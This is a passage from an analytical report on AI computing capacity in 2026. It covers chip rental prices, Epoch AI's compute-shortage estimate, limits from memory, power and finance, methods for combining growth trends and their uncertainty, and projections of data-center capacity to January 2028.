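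Other prices fell less or were still rising. Ornn's hourly price for the B200 dropped 8.8% between November 8 and 24. If the price had been 111% above its January level before that drop, it would still have been 92% above it afterward. EconoTimes' implied prices for the week to November 28 rose for the H100, H200 and B200 and fell only for the B300. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17 that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips were paying up to twice their original rate.

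These reports can all be accurate, because a multi-year rent reflects expectations about later years. If a chip rents for $6 an hour this year and is expected to rent for $4 next year and $3 the year after, a fair three-year contract would cost about $4.33 an hour. If customers then expect rents a third lower in the second and third years, the contract price falls 18% while today's rent stays at $6. Steep falls in multi-year contract prices alongside fairly steady hourly prices suggest that customers expected the shortage to ease, though it hadn't yet ended.

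A change in US export rules also put chips on the market. From November 19, data centers in countries including Singapore and Malaysia needed a license to buy advanced American chips if they provided substantial capacity to Chinese customers. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* reports that companies that had bought chips to serve those customers began offering thousands of B300s to others. Liquid Compute's B300 price fell 7% from its late October level. This moved computing capacity between customers without adding to the world total.

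The size of the installation also mattered. SemiAnalysis reported on December 4 that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 had fallen 10% in November. Elon Musk replied that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips but rising significantly for large blocks with good networking, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. Musk has an interest in high rents because SpaceX sells computing capacity. But SpaceX had cut its own hourly price for Blackwell chips by about 30%, and Musk was looking to rent GB300s that were already running.

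World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, citing TechCrunch, cautions that the data for all the indices come mostly from neoclouds, while the largest cloud companies account for most of the demand. Long private contracts also dominate the market, so a change in the hourly price affects most users only when they renew.

### Epoch AI's compute crunch estimate

In May 2026 Epoch AI tried to measure the shortage directly by comparing the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with the number people wanted. For capacity, it used its estimate that the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 500 million to 20 billion output tokens a second. The chips' total computing speed had been growing 3.4-fold a year and their memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. The slower of the two limits growth in the long run, so Epoch AI projected that capacity would grow 3.4-fold a year.

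Demand is harder to measure. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the research firm Exponential View estimated about 5 billion for all providers. Both totals had been growing roughly tenfold a year. Epoch AI also estimated that if the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple, they would use between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The low estimate is based on Meta, whose 85,000 employees had used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 1 million output tokens each per day. The high estimate is based on Apple, where some engineers could spend $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6.

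If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, the ratio between them grows 2.9-fold. The date of the crunch then depends on the starting point:

| Requests | Capacity, output tokens per second | Demand assumed | Demand overtakes capacity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens in, all providers' current use | 20 billion | 0.56 billion | 3.3 years |
| 25,000 tokens in, heavy use by engineers | 6 billion | 4 billion | 4 to 5 months |
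| 128,000 tokens in, heavy use by engineers | 0.5 billion | 4 billion | already short |

The estimate therefore gives little reason to expect a shortage for short questions, but a strong one for agents that work through long tasks.

The capacity figures leave out about 60% of the world's AI computing speed, because they cover only two kinds of chips. They also overstate capacity by counting all of those chips as used for inference, when developers need many of them for training. The demand figures mix large and small models, so a tenfold rise in tokens could require much less than a tenfold rise in computing. Providers also changed their prices during the period, and cheaper tokens attract more use. Epoch AI acknowledges most of these problems and calls its estimates highly uncertain.

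RenewEconomy's *Spitting chips* separately estimates that demand grows six- to tenfold a year and that supply catches up around 2028. After that, rents for older chips would fall towards the cost of running them. Epoch AI's later estimate of 4.6-fold growth in agentic capacity also implies that the shortage builds more slowly than in the May projection.

Epoch AI predicted that a crunch would raise the price of tokens from large models. Chip rents rose after May, but Kress said in November that the average token price had fallen nearly 60% since May. This shows that token prices can fall while chip rents rise. It doesn't show that the largest models became cheaper, because the average can also fall when users move to smaller models or when software improves.

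### The rebound effect

When a technology needs less of a resource for each task, people tend to use the technology more, which offsets part of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. If use grows so much that total consumption of the resource rises, they call it the Jevons effect, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in 1865.

Suppose better software halves the computing needed for each token and the price of a token halves with it. The result depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If the price halves, use multiplies by 2 to the power of the elasticity:

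| Elasticity | Tokens used | Total computing needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | 1.41 times |

Only in the last case does better software make the shortage of chips worse. In the first it frees some of them.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. The investment firm Galaxy argues in *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure* that customers who switch to cheaper open models spend the savings on more tokens. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, was handling 125 times as many tokens as in January 2025, and open models had grown from 27% to 75% of the volume. But if budgets stay flat, as Galaxy supposes they might, the price elasticity of demand for tokens is exactly 1, which isn't enough to raise the demand for chips.

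World Journal reports that recent data from OpenRouter and the payments company Ramp show total spending on AI stagnating, partly because use hasn't grown as fast as token prices have fallen. That suggests an elasticity of 1 or less among the customers covered.

A rise in use after a price cut doesn't prove a rebound. Models also became better at programming in 2026, which would have attracted users even without a price cut. After a 60% cut, use has to grow to more than 2.5 times its previous level before total spending rises, and no public data show how much of such growth the price cut caused. A forecaster can safely assume that some of the savings from better software will go into more use, but treating the rebound as a fixed law would go too far.

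Cheaper models can also keep old chips in demand. In *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, Ornn estimates that the cheapest suitable open model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. Customers can run open models on rented hardware they choose, including older chips. Ornn isn't a neutral observer, since it sells data on chip rents and plans to profit from trading in them.

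### Chips, memory and packaging

A new data center needs chips, a building with power, and money. Whichever is scarcest determines how much it adds:

> New running capacity = the smallest of (chips delivered, chips that the powered building can hold, chips that the owner can pay for)

If 100,000 chips arrive at a site with power for 80,000, only 80,000 can run. A lower chip price adds no compute there until the site gets more power.

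**High-bandwidth memory** is made of memory chips stacked next to the processor. Its makers also produce ordinary memory, called DRAM, and have been shifting production towards AI. SemiAnalysis reported in spring 2026 that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year, and Blockworks' *Friday Charts* reported in July that DRAM prices had risen tenfold. Large buyers with long-term agreements probably pay less than these market prices. The research firm TrendForce, cited in The New Indian Express, expects supplies to stay tight through 2027. Memory was a binding limit in 2026 and directly offset part of the gain from better processors.

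**Chip packaging** joins the processor and its memory into one unit. TSMC in Taiwan does most of this work for AI chips but doesn't publish prices or waiting times, so delivery times for finished products serve as indirect evidence. In November, new orders for the B300 took 26 to 40 weeks and those for the GB300 took 14 to 26, according to eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays*. Both products contain the same packaged processor, so packaging can't explain the extra wait for the B300. Packaged volumes were also growing fast. Broadcom's quarterly TPU shipments, for example, rose 65%. Packaging probably held back total output in 2026, but the public evidence doesn't show how much of the limit came from packaging and how much from memory.

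Supply grew throughout the shortage. Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter to October was $107.6 billion, 110% more than a year earlier. Rents rose because demand grew faster than supply.

### Power and buildings

**Grid connections** take more than eight years in PJM, according to EPRI. The grid limited new sites in crowded regions, though a developer with an approved connection could build without delay. Political opposition may lengthen the wait. World Journal reports that Democratic politicians have proposed restricting where companies can build data centers or halting construction.

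**Transformers** lower the grid's high voltage for use on the site. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average US wait for a large one at 128 weeks in mid-2025. A developer who ordered one at the start of a two-year construction project would have a finished building without power for nearly six months. The wait mainly affects developers who don't order early, and large companies can reserve equipment before choosing a site.

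**Gas turbines** are the main alternative to the grid. Many models had waits of five to seven years, so turbines were a binding limit for large gas plants ordered in 2026. Developers could avoid this wait by using smaller engines or, in sunny places, off-grid solar.

**Construction** of a large data center takes roughly two years, so the supply available in 2026 depended mostly on decisions made in 2024. A company that decided to build when rents began rising in spring 2026 can expect to open in 2028. In that same spring, SemiAnalysis found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open by August or September. In October, an executive at the neocloud Nebius predicted that the company's 2027 capacity would also sell out, according to 고 in *"AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박*.

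Construction time was the most general limit in 2026, because it applied even to companies with plenty of money. Announced capacity is also a poor guide to how much will open. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, said many projects had been canceled or had turned out much smaller than planned, according to Hindustan Times. The startup Arcee lost a deal for computing capacity when its partner's data center was delayed.

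### Money

Large cloud companies have paid for most of their data centers with cash from their other businesses. Their investment has been growing by about 70% a year, and cash flow rarely grows that fast. If a company invests 60% of its cash flow, and cash flow grows by 20% a year while investment grows by 70%, investment would exceed cash flow after about 18 months. The company would then have to borrow the difference or slow its investment. *Spitting chips* estimates that spending on data centers outside China will reach $2 trillion in 2028, with debt covering a growing share, but describes its later figures as directional only.

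Neoclouds already depend on borrowing, and interest rates affect their costs far more than electricity prices do. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026), a sceptical commentary on the industry, reports that CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded about 18% in late November. Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site has about $24 billion of servers and network equipment. At a return of 18% instead of 6.4%, the yearly cost of this equipment would rise from $5.8 billion to $7.7 billion. The increase is more than three times the site's electricity bill and would raise the cost of a chip-hour from $2.02 to about $2.47.

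Borrowers with a reliable customer pay less to borrow. Waters reports that banks were arranging a $4.5 billion loan to CoreWeave tied to a contract with Meta, so the banks were relying on Meta's credit. Nvidia also helps neoclouds finance purchases of its equipment, but in November it reduced its commitments from $36 billion to $32 billion. The commitments take effect only if the neocloud finds other financing.

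For AI developers, the limit is how fast revenue and new investment can grow. If Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew fourfold a year, the rate Epoch AI found, it would rise from nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 to about $40 billion in the same quarter of 2027. If Anthropic's average rent also rose by 60% in a year, as the one-year H100 rent did, four times the budget would buy only 2.5 times as much computing. Its average rent would probably rise less than that, because Anthropic has long contracts at older prices.

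Finance was not the main limit for the largest companies in 2026. SpaceX, for example, secured $40 billion of debt to buy chips and expand its data centers, according to Musk, as reported by Asianet Newsable. By November, finance had become a limit for weaker neoclouds and perhaps for some developers. World Journal cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion, after lowering its target from $30 billion.

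### How to tell which limit binds

1. Compare the rent on new contracts with the full cost of a chip-hour, including the owner's actual cost of capital. If they are close, a shortage of chips or sites isn't raising the price, and demand is probably the limit.
2. If the rent is far above the cost, find out what is standing idle. Chips in storage mean that power or buildings are short. Powered buildings with empty racks mean that chips are short.
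3. If chips are short, look at products that share some parts but not others. The RTX PRO 6000 uses neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, yet its price rose from $8,565 at its launch in 2025 to $16,000. That points to memory production in general, along with strong demand.
4. If sites are short, list the delivery date of each item the site needs. Only the latest date matters, so a faster transformer won't help a site that is still waiting for its grid connection.
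5. If chips and powered sites are both available but orders fall through, check interest rates, deposits and the customers' credit.
6. Repeat the test for the region and size of installation in question. A surplus of 1,000-chip blocks in Malaysia can exist at the same time as a shortage of 50,000-chip clusters in Texas.

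## Combine the trends without counting anything twice

An estimate of compute growth multiplies several trends, so an improvement that enters it twice inflates the result more every year. If an analyst counts a gain of 40% a year twice, the total is more than five times too large after five years. The following procedure prevents most such errors:

1. Fix the quantity and the period. The compute that companies bought in 2025 and the compute they were running at the end of that year need different data.
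2. Choose one measure of performance and keep to it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists growth of 2.6-fold in a year for computing capacity and 4.6-fold for agentic inference capacity, and both figures describe the same stock of chips.
3. Write the quantity as a product of factors whose units cancel. Dollars multiplied by operations per second per dollar leave operations per second.
4. Take each known improvement, such as a shorter number format, and check that only one factor includes it.
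5. Multiply the yearly factors.
6. Give each factor a range and carry the ranges through to the result.

### How much of the growth came from spending

Epoch AI's study of chip sales provides the data to apply this method to past years, measuring compute as the total processing performance of the chips sold in each calendar year. Its quarterly figures add up to spending of $38.9 billion in 2023, $120.3 billion in 2024 and $196.0 billion in 2025, in 2025 dollars. The average dollar bought 23% more processing performance in 2024 than in 2023, and 91% more in 2025 than in 2024.

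| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 | Both years together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.10 times | 1.63 times | 5.04 times |
| Performance per dollar | 1.23 times | 1.91 times | 2.35 times |
| Compute bought | 3.81 times | 3.12 times | 11.9 times |
| Share due to cheaper computing | 15% | 57% | 35% |

The last row divides the logarithm of the price-performance factor by the logarithm of the compute factor. For the first year, that is ln 1.23 ÷ ln 3.81, or 0.207 ÷ 1.338. Dividing the percentage increases wouldn't work, because part of the rise in compute comes from the two increases acting together.

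In 2024 companies bought more of roughly the same chips, and in 2025 they switched to Blackwell. Cheaper computing's share averages 35% over both years, which hides the large difference between them. This average is lower than the 41% calculated from cloud companies' total investment because tracked spending on chips grew about 2.2 times a year, faster than total investment.

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that newly installed compute had grown 2.7-fold in 2025, less than the 3.1-fold growth in the table. Allowing for a one-quarter delay between sale and installation widens the gap. The chips that started running in 2025 would be those sold between October 2024 and September 2025, and their combined performance was 3.3 times that of the chips sold in the previous four quarters.

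The difference more likely comes from how compute is measured. The 2.7-fold growth figure is in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI bases on 8-bit speed, so each GB300 counts for a third less than in the chip study. Reducing the GB300's contribution by a third lowers the compute bought in 2025 by 12% and the growth to 2.7-fold. It also lowers the three-year total from 22 million H100s to 20 million, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate of all the capacity sold by the end of 2025. This explanation is an inference from the published figures, and revisions to the sales data could also have contributed.

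By the 8-bit measure, price-performance rose 68% in 2025 instead of 91%, and cheaper computing explains about half of that year's growth instead of 57%.

### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose a company has a fixed budget of $8.5 billion a year for the one-gigawatt site in Epoch AI's cost model. Electricity takes up 7% of that budget. If its price halves, the same computing costs $8.2 billion, so the company can buy 3.6% more computing. Even if electricity were free, the company could buy only 7.5% more.

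The benefit of chips with 49% better price-performance depends on whether they are faster or cheaper. If a new chip has the same price and power consumption as the old one but is 49% faster, costs stay the same and the budget buys 49% more computing. If the new chip is no faster but costs a third less, only the server bill falls. Assuming the rest of the server gets cheaper by the same proportion, servers cost $3.4 billion a year instead of $5.1 billion, and the budget buys 25% more computing.

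Real improvements usually fall between these two cases. Newer chips also do about 40% more computing per watt each year, so the same work needs a smaller building and less electricity. If building and electricity costs fall in proportion while network and other costs stay the same, the budget buys 39% more computing.

Now suppose that better software needs only a third of the computation for the same result, which is roughly the yearly gain that the evidence best supports. The budget then buys three times as many results:

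> Results per year = budget ÷ (cost per operation × operations per result)

| Change | Yearly cost of the original work | Results from the original budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8.5 billion | 1.00 |
| Electricity at half price | $8.2 billion | 1.04 |
| Servers a third cheaper, same power | $6.8 billion | 1.25 |
| Chips 49% better per dollar and 40% better per watt | $6.1 billion | 1.39 |
| Chips 49% faster, same price and power | $5.7 billion | 1.49 |
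| Software that needs a third of the computation | $2.8 billion | 3.00 |
| Half-price electricity, chips better per dollar and per watt, and the software | $2.0 billion | 4.3 |

The gain from software multiplies the gain from cheaper equipment, so better chips and software together give 4.2 times as many results. Halving the price of electricity as well raises that only to 4.3 times.

### Improvements that appear in two trends

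**Low precision.** An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and a GB300 does about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations. Of this 7.6-fold difference, a factor of 2.5 comes from higher speed at equal precision and a factor of 3 from using 4 bits instead of 8. The model also needs software to stay accurate with 4-bit numbers, so a report on software progress may count the same factor of 3. Multiplying 7.6 by 3 gives 23, which is three times too high. An analyst can credit the gain from 4-bit arithmetic to either the chip or the software, but not both. Using total processing performance as the measure credits the chip with a factor of 3.8, which leaves a factor of 2 for the software.

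**AI prices.** When the price of a fixed result falls, part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware. Gundlach and colleagues' figures for GPQA Diamond can be split into three factors:

> 1.15 (lower margins) × 1.43 (cheaper hardware) × 3.2 (better algorithms) = 5.3

The factor for margins is the yearly fall in price for all models divided by that for open-weight models. On the mathematics benchmark it is 2.5, so competition can account for a large part of a fall in price. Competition can't keep lowering prices, because sellers eventually have no margin left to cut.

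A customer who wants to know how many more answers a budget will buy should use the factor of 5.3 alone, because it already includes better chips. Multiplying it by 1.49 for those chips gives 7.9, which is about 50% too high. A company that buys its own chips should multiply its hardware gain by the software factor, but both must rest on the same assumption about hardware. The software factor of 3.2 assumes that hardware improved by a factor of 1.43, for a combined gain of 4.6. An analyst who believes that hardware improved by a factor of 2 should lower the software factor to 2.3, which keeps the combined gain at 4.6. Multiplying 2 by 3.2 instead would overstate the gain as 6.4.

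Growth in compute equals growth in spending times growth in performance per dollar. It also equals growth in power times growth in performance per watt. For the leading systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the first method gives 1.9 × 1.32, or 2.5 times a year, and the second gives 2.0 × 1.34, or 2.7 times a year. The results differ slightly because the researchers fitted each trend separately. Multiplying growth in spending by growth in both performance per dollar and performance per watt gives 3.4, which counts much of the chips' improvement twice.

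The two methods are most useful as a check on each other. For example, Epoch AI used OpenAI's power capacity to estimate that the company's computing capacity quadrupled in 2025. If an estimate based on spending gave tenfold growth for the same year, at least one of the inputs would have to be wrong.

**Inflation.** Combining spending that includes inflation with the inflation-adjusted 49% for price-performance, instead of 45%, overstates growth by about 3% a year.

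### Carry the uncertainty through

Multiplying the low ends of several ranges, and then the high ends, gives a range that is too wide, because independent estimates are unlikely all to be wrong in the same direction. A better method is to convert each range to natural logarithms, take half its width, and combine the half-widths:

> Half-width of the product = √(*h*₁² + *h*₂² + *h*₃²)

The table applies this to one year's growth in the effective compute that companies buy. The spending range is an assumption, and the other ranges come from the 90% intervals for price-performance and for algorithms on GPQA Diamond.

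| Factor | Estimate | Range | Half-width in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.70 | 1.50 to 1.93 | 0.13 |
| Price-performance, before inflation adjustment | 1.45 | 1.32 to 1.62 | 0.10 |
| Software | 3.2 | 1.5 to 6.8 | 0.76 |
| Product | 7.9 | 3.6 to 17 | 0.77 |

Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together would have given a range of 3 to 21. Almost all the uncertainty comes from software. Even knowing spending and price-performance exactly would narrow the range only to 3.7 to 17, so an analyst with limited time should work on the software estimate first.

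The formula assumes that errors in one factor are independent of errors in another, which is often false for chip data. Nvidia reported $11 billion in Blackwell revenue for one quarter. If the price per chip was between $33,000 and $42,000, Nvidia sold between 262,000 and 333,000 chips. The higher price corresponds to the lower number of chips, so the errors cancel when price and number are multiplied. Treating the two ranges as independent would instead put revenue between $8.6 billion and $14 billion.

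A Monte Carlo simulation can handle such links. The computer picks a random value for each input from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. If two parts of the calculation use the same price, each run uses one value for both. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes this method for TPUs, where revenue, production costs, Broadcom's margin and the mix of models are uncertain. The middle 90% of the results gives the interval.

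If all chip prices were 15% too high in every year, the estimated growth in compute wouldn't change, because constant percentage errors cancel out in growth rates. But if only the Blackwell prices were 15% too high, growth in 2025 would have been 3.4-fold instead of 3.1-fold, because Blackwell's share of spending rose from 6% to 66% between 2024 and 2025.

Best estimates can also mislead when a conclusion requires several conditions to hold at once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* examines whether AI could keep accelerating its own development with no additional chips or researchers. In its model, two ratios must both be above 1 for this to happen. Relative to the growth in research effort, the first measures how fast AI becomes more efficient at tasks it can already do, and the second measures how fast it learns to do new ones. The best estimates are 1.07 and 3.45,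 which suggest that the acceleration would happen. But both ratios were above 1 in only 49% of 200,000 simulated draws.

The second ratio had a median of 2.01 in the simulation, well below 3.45, because the best estimates of some inputs weren't in the middle of their ranges. The two ratios share a denominator, the growth in research staff. Treating them as independent would have given 56% × 85%, or 48%, so the shared denominator hardly affected the result in this case.

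### Do the declines reinforce one another?

This report has so far treated each trend as separate, but cheaper computing could help engineers design better chips or write better software, which would make computing cheaper still. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that the strength of such a loop is the product of the strengths of its links, so one weak link is enough to make the whole loop weak. Suppose that 10% more computing speeds up chip design by 2%, and that 10% faster design work raises price-performance by 3%. The loop's strength is then 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so an initial gain of 10% leads to a further gain of only 0.6%.

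**AI in chip design.** Better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips (Chan et al., 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). AI tools may strengthen this link. Synopsys, which sells chip design software, claims that AI made one workflow up to 50 times as fast (cited in Wang, 2026, *Between Spark and Silicon*). The workflow produces and checks the code that describes a chip's logic, which is only one stage of a project that also includes physical layout, manufacturing and testing. If this stage takes 15% of a two-year project, making it 50 times as fast saves about three and a half months.

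At best, that would raise price-performance growth from 49% to about 60% a year, assuming design time alone set the pace of progress and each generation still brought the same improvement. But Wang finds no public data that show whether engineers now complete acceptable designs faster, and warns against multiplying vendors' speedups together. A 2024 industry survey found that only 14% of chip projects produced a working chip on the first manufacturing attempt, and 75% were late. The survey was sponsored by a vendor and relied on self-reports, but it suggests that writing code quickly isn't the main difficulty.

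**AI in software research.** The loop is shorter in software research because a new method needs no factory. AI-written kernels have shortened some training runs slightly, and AI developers use coding agents heavily. Epoch AI found that in the autumn of 2026, coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month. This figure doesn't measure how much more research they completed.

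Cunningham and colleagues estimated the effect on research, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to measure AI capability. For progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power, each additional point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Based on the gains that AI engineers report, they put the figure at around 9% since coding agents appeared. The loop therefore adds to progress but isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. They do see signs that it is getting stronger.

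*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* is more favorable to a self-sustaining loop, which occurs in 49% of its draws, but its author warns that this figure isn't a probability. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments. Chan et al. list both this need and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas as possible brakes.

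Wright's law suggests that AI chips should get cheaper as more are produced, but the evidence for this is weak. From the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, cumulative sales of the H100 and H200 rose nearly fivefold, or a little over two doublings, according to Epoch AI's chip study. The assumed price fell from $30,000 to $26,000, or about 6% per doubling, compared with 20% for solar modules. Some of that drop may reflect competition from newer chips.

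One reason is that manufacturing makes up little of the price. You et al. estimate that a B200 costs about $6,000 to make and sells for $30,000 to $40,000. If making the chip became 20% cheaper and Nvidia passed on the whole saving, the price would fall by 3% to 4%. Higher volume can also improve a buyer's bargaining position. You et al. estimate that Broadcom's margin on TPUs was 55% to 70% in its 2023 fiscal year and is now 50% to 65%. A change from the middle of the first range to the middle of the second would cut Google's price by 12%, but the ranges overlap so much that the margin may not have changed. In 2026 higher production also raised costs, because demand for AI chips drove up the price of memory.

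**Revenue can pay for the next compute purchase.** This link has the best evidence. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May, or about $11 billion a quarter. Its compute bill for the second quarter was reportedly about $6 billion, so revenue could have covered that bill, though not necessarily all of the company's other costs. In all of 2023, Anthropic had spent only $433 million on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI.

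Revenue growth doesn't show that cheaper computing caused it. Anthropic's models also became much better at programming, and customers would have paid for that even if chips hadn't improved. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that investment by the large cloud companies, which buy most of the chips, would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Further growth would then depend on lenders and investors as well as customers.

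### The case that spending does most of the work

Three sets of data let us compare larger budgets with cheaper computing. The third comes from dividing Epoch AI's growth rate for training compute by its growth rate for training cost, so it is only a rough guide if the two trends cover different years.

| Compute | Growth per year | Growth in spending | Growth per dollar | Spending's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
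| Chips sold, 2023 to 2025 | 3.4 times | 2.2 times | 1.53 times | 65% |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.9 times | 1.32 times | 70% |
| Training of frontier language models | 5 times | 3.5 times | 1.43 times | 78% |

Spending accounts for about two thirds or more of the growth in each case. Companies bought nearly 12 times as much computing in 2025 as in 2023. If they had spent no more on chips than in 2023, they would have bought 2.4 times as much. If spending had grown as it did but chips hadn't improved, they would have bought five times as much.

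These calculations divide up the growth but don't show what caused it. Companies might have spent much less if chips hadn't improved, because each new model would have cost more to train and run, so better chips may have caused some of the spending. Spending may also lead to better chips, since Nvidia's record sales help pay for its next designs. The timing gives little support to the idea that cheaper chips set off the spending. Tracked spending tripled in 2024, when performance per dollar rose by only 23%, and grew far more slowly in 2025, when performance per dollar nearly doubled. Two yearly changes are too few to settle the matter, but they show that spending can grow enormously even when costs fall modestly.

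## Extend the trends and test them against past forecasts

Larger budgets have produced about two thirds of the growth in compute, so anyone who projects that growth forward assumes that budgets will keep rising, though companies can cut them within months. Forecasters therefore have to check a projection against evidence other than the trend, such as data centers under construction and how earlier forecasts turned out.

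### Fit a line and look for breaks

Growth at a constant percentage becomes a straight line when the data are converted to logarithms. The usual method is to fit

> ln(capacity) = *a* + *g* × time

by choosing the *a* and *g* that bring the line closest to the data. Capacity then grows by a factor of e^*g* each year. Epoch AI's records for the largest data center run from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. They give a *g* of about 1.19, or growth of 3.3-fold a year. Extended to January 1, 2028, the line reaches 5.2 million.

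Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for that date has an upper bound of 7.6 million. The interval is symmetric in logarithms, so its lower bound is about 3.6 million. It accounts for the records' scatter around the line, but not for errors in the records themselves. Allowing for those errors widens the range of growth rates to between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. Extending the line from June 2026 at those two rates gives roughly 3 to 10 million.

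A trend line can also hide a change in the growth rate. The 3.3-fold yearly growth in Epoch AI's *AI chip production* includes the surge of 2023, while Epoch AI's later 2.5-fold figure excludes it. Over three years, 3.3-fold yearly growth multiplies capacity by 36 and 2.5-fold growth multiplies it by 16, so ignoring the change would more than double the forecast.

An analyst can look for a break in a trend by fitting separate lines before and after a suspected date. That date should come from an outside event, such as the release of ChatGPT, because an analyst who tries every possible date will nearly always find one that seems to matter. Analysts can also leave out the last year of data, forecast it from the rest, and check whether the real figures fall inside the forecast interval.

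Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that current trends will continue until 2030 but lists several developments that could change that. Growth could slow if investors lose confidence, governments regulate tightly, or chips or energy run short, and it could speed up if AI automates much of its own research.

### Why three years of data look more certain than they are

Performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with an interval of 36% to 66%. Over three years, that range compounds to a gain of 2.5 to 4.6 times. Most of the gain came from the single switch from Hopper to Blackwell chips, and we can't tell from one switch how much the gain varies between generations. The fit uses 12 quarters of data, which makes the interval look fairly narrow, but neighboring quarters largely repeat the same information because buyers mostly order the same chips from one quarter to the next.

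Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, offer a more realistic way to calculate the uncertainty. They assume that each year's improvement is an average rate plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate instead of fading. In its simplest form, the typical error of a forecast, in logarithms, is

> *K* × √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *K* is the typical size of a shock, *τ* is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the average. The first term under the root comes from future shocks, and the second comes from not knowing the true average.

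There are only two yearly changes for AI chips, gains of 23% in 2024 and 91% in 2025, so *m* is 2 and *K* is about 0.31. The typical error three years ahead is 0.31 × √7.5, or 0.85, which is a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The central forecast is that a dollar will buy 3.6 times as much computing, but anything from 1.5 to 8.4 times would be unsurprising. With 20 yearly changes and the same *K*, the error factor would shrink to 1.8. These ranges are rough because two yearly changes are hardly enough to estimate *K*.

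### A projection to January 2028

The trend line gives 5.2 million H100-equivalents for the largest single site, but Epoch AI found no site that large due by then. The largest it found is Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, at 3.7 million on January 1, 2028. A site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, built by the developer QTS, is due to reach 3.5 million in November 2027. A Google site called Goodnight and OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates are next, with 2.0 million each. A sensible middle case is therefore 3.7 million, 29% below the trend line. The high case is the trend line's 5.2 million, and the low case is 2.0 million, which assumes both Hyperion and Cedar Rapids are late.

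Delays are common enough to take seriously. Comparing Epoch AI's expectations from June 2026 with its database in early December gives a short test:

| Site | Expected by late 2026 | In the December database |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 1.48 million |
| Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million | 1.02 million |
| Prometheus | 1.0 million | 0.77 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 0.99 million | not among the five largest, so at most 0.77 million |
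| New Carlisle | 0.82 million | 0.82 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 0.74 million | 0.77 million |

Two of the six fell well short within six months, although revised estimates may explain part of the difference. Projected dates can also become earlier. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* projected Hyperion for late 2029 or 2030, about two years later than the current projection.

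The world total can be estimated from chip sales. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, 13 million of them in that year. If sales in 2026 grew 2.5-fold, they added 33 million, for a total of 53 million. The cases differ in how fast sales grow in 2027. In the low case, spending stays flat and sales grow only because chips improve. In the middle case, the trend since 2024 continues, and in the high case, growth returns to 3.3-fold.

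| January 2028 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest site, H100-equivalents | 2.0 million | 3.7 million | 5.2 million |
| Growth in yearly chip sales in 2027 | 1.5 times | 2.5 times | 3.3 times |
| Total sold | 103 million | 137 million | 163 million |
| Running, if installation takes one or two quarters | 75 to 89 million | 86 to 108 million | 92 to 123 million |
| Power for the chips sold in 2027 | 30 GW | 49 GW | 65 GW |

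The ranges for running chips overlap, so the installation delay matters about as much as the growth rate. The power figures start from the 1.2 kilowatts of grid power that a GB200 site needs per H100-equivalent, and assume efficiency improves 40% a year for two years. In the middle case, the chips sold in 2027 alone would need more than the 44 GW that all the world's AI data centers had in December 2026, so the high case is unlikely.

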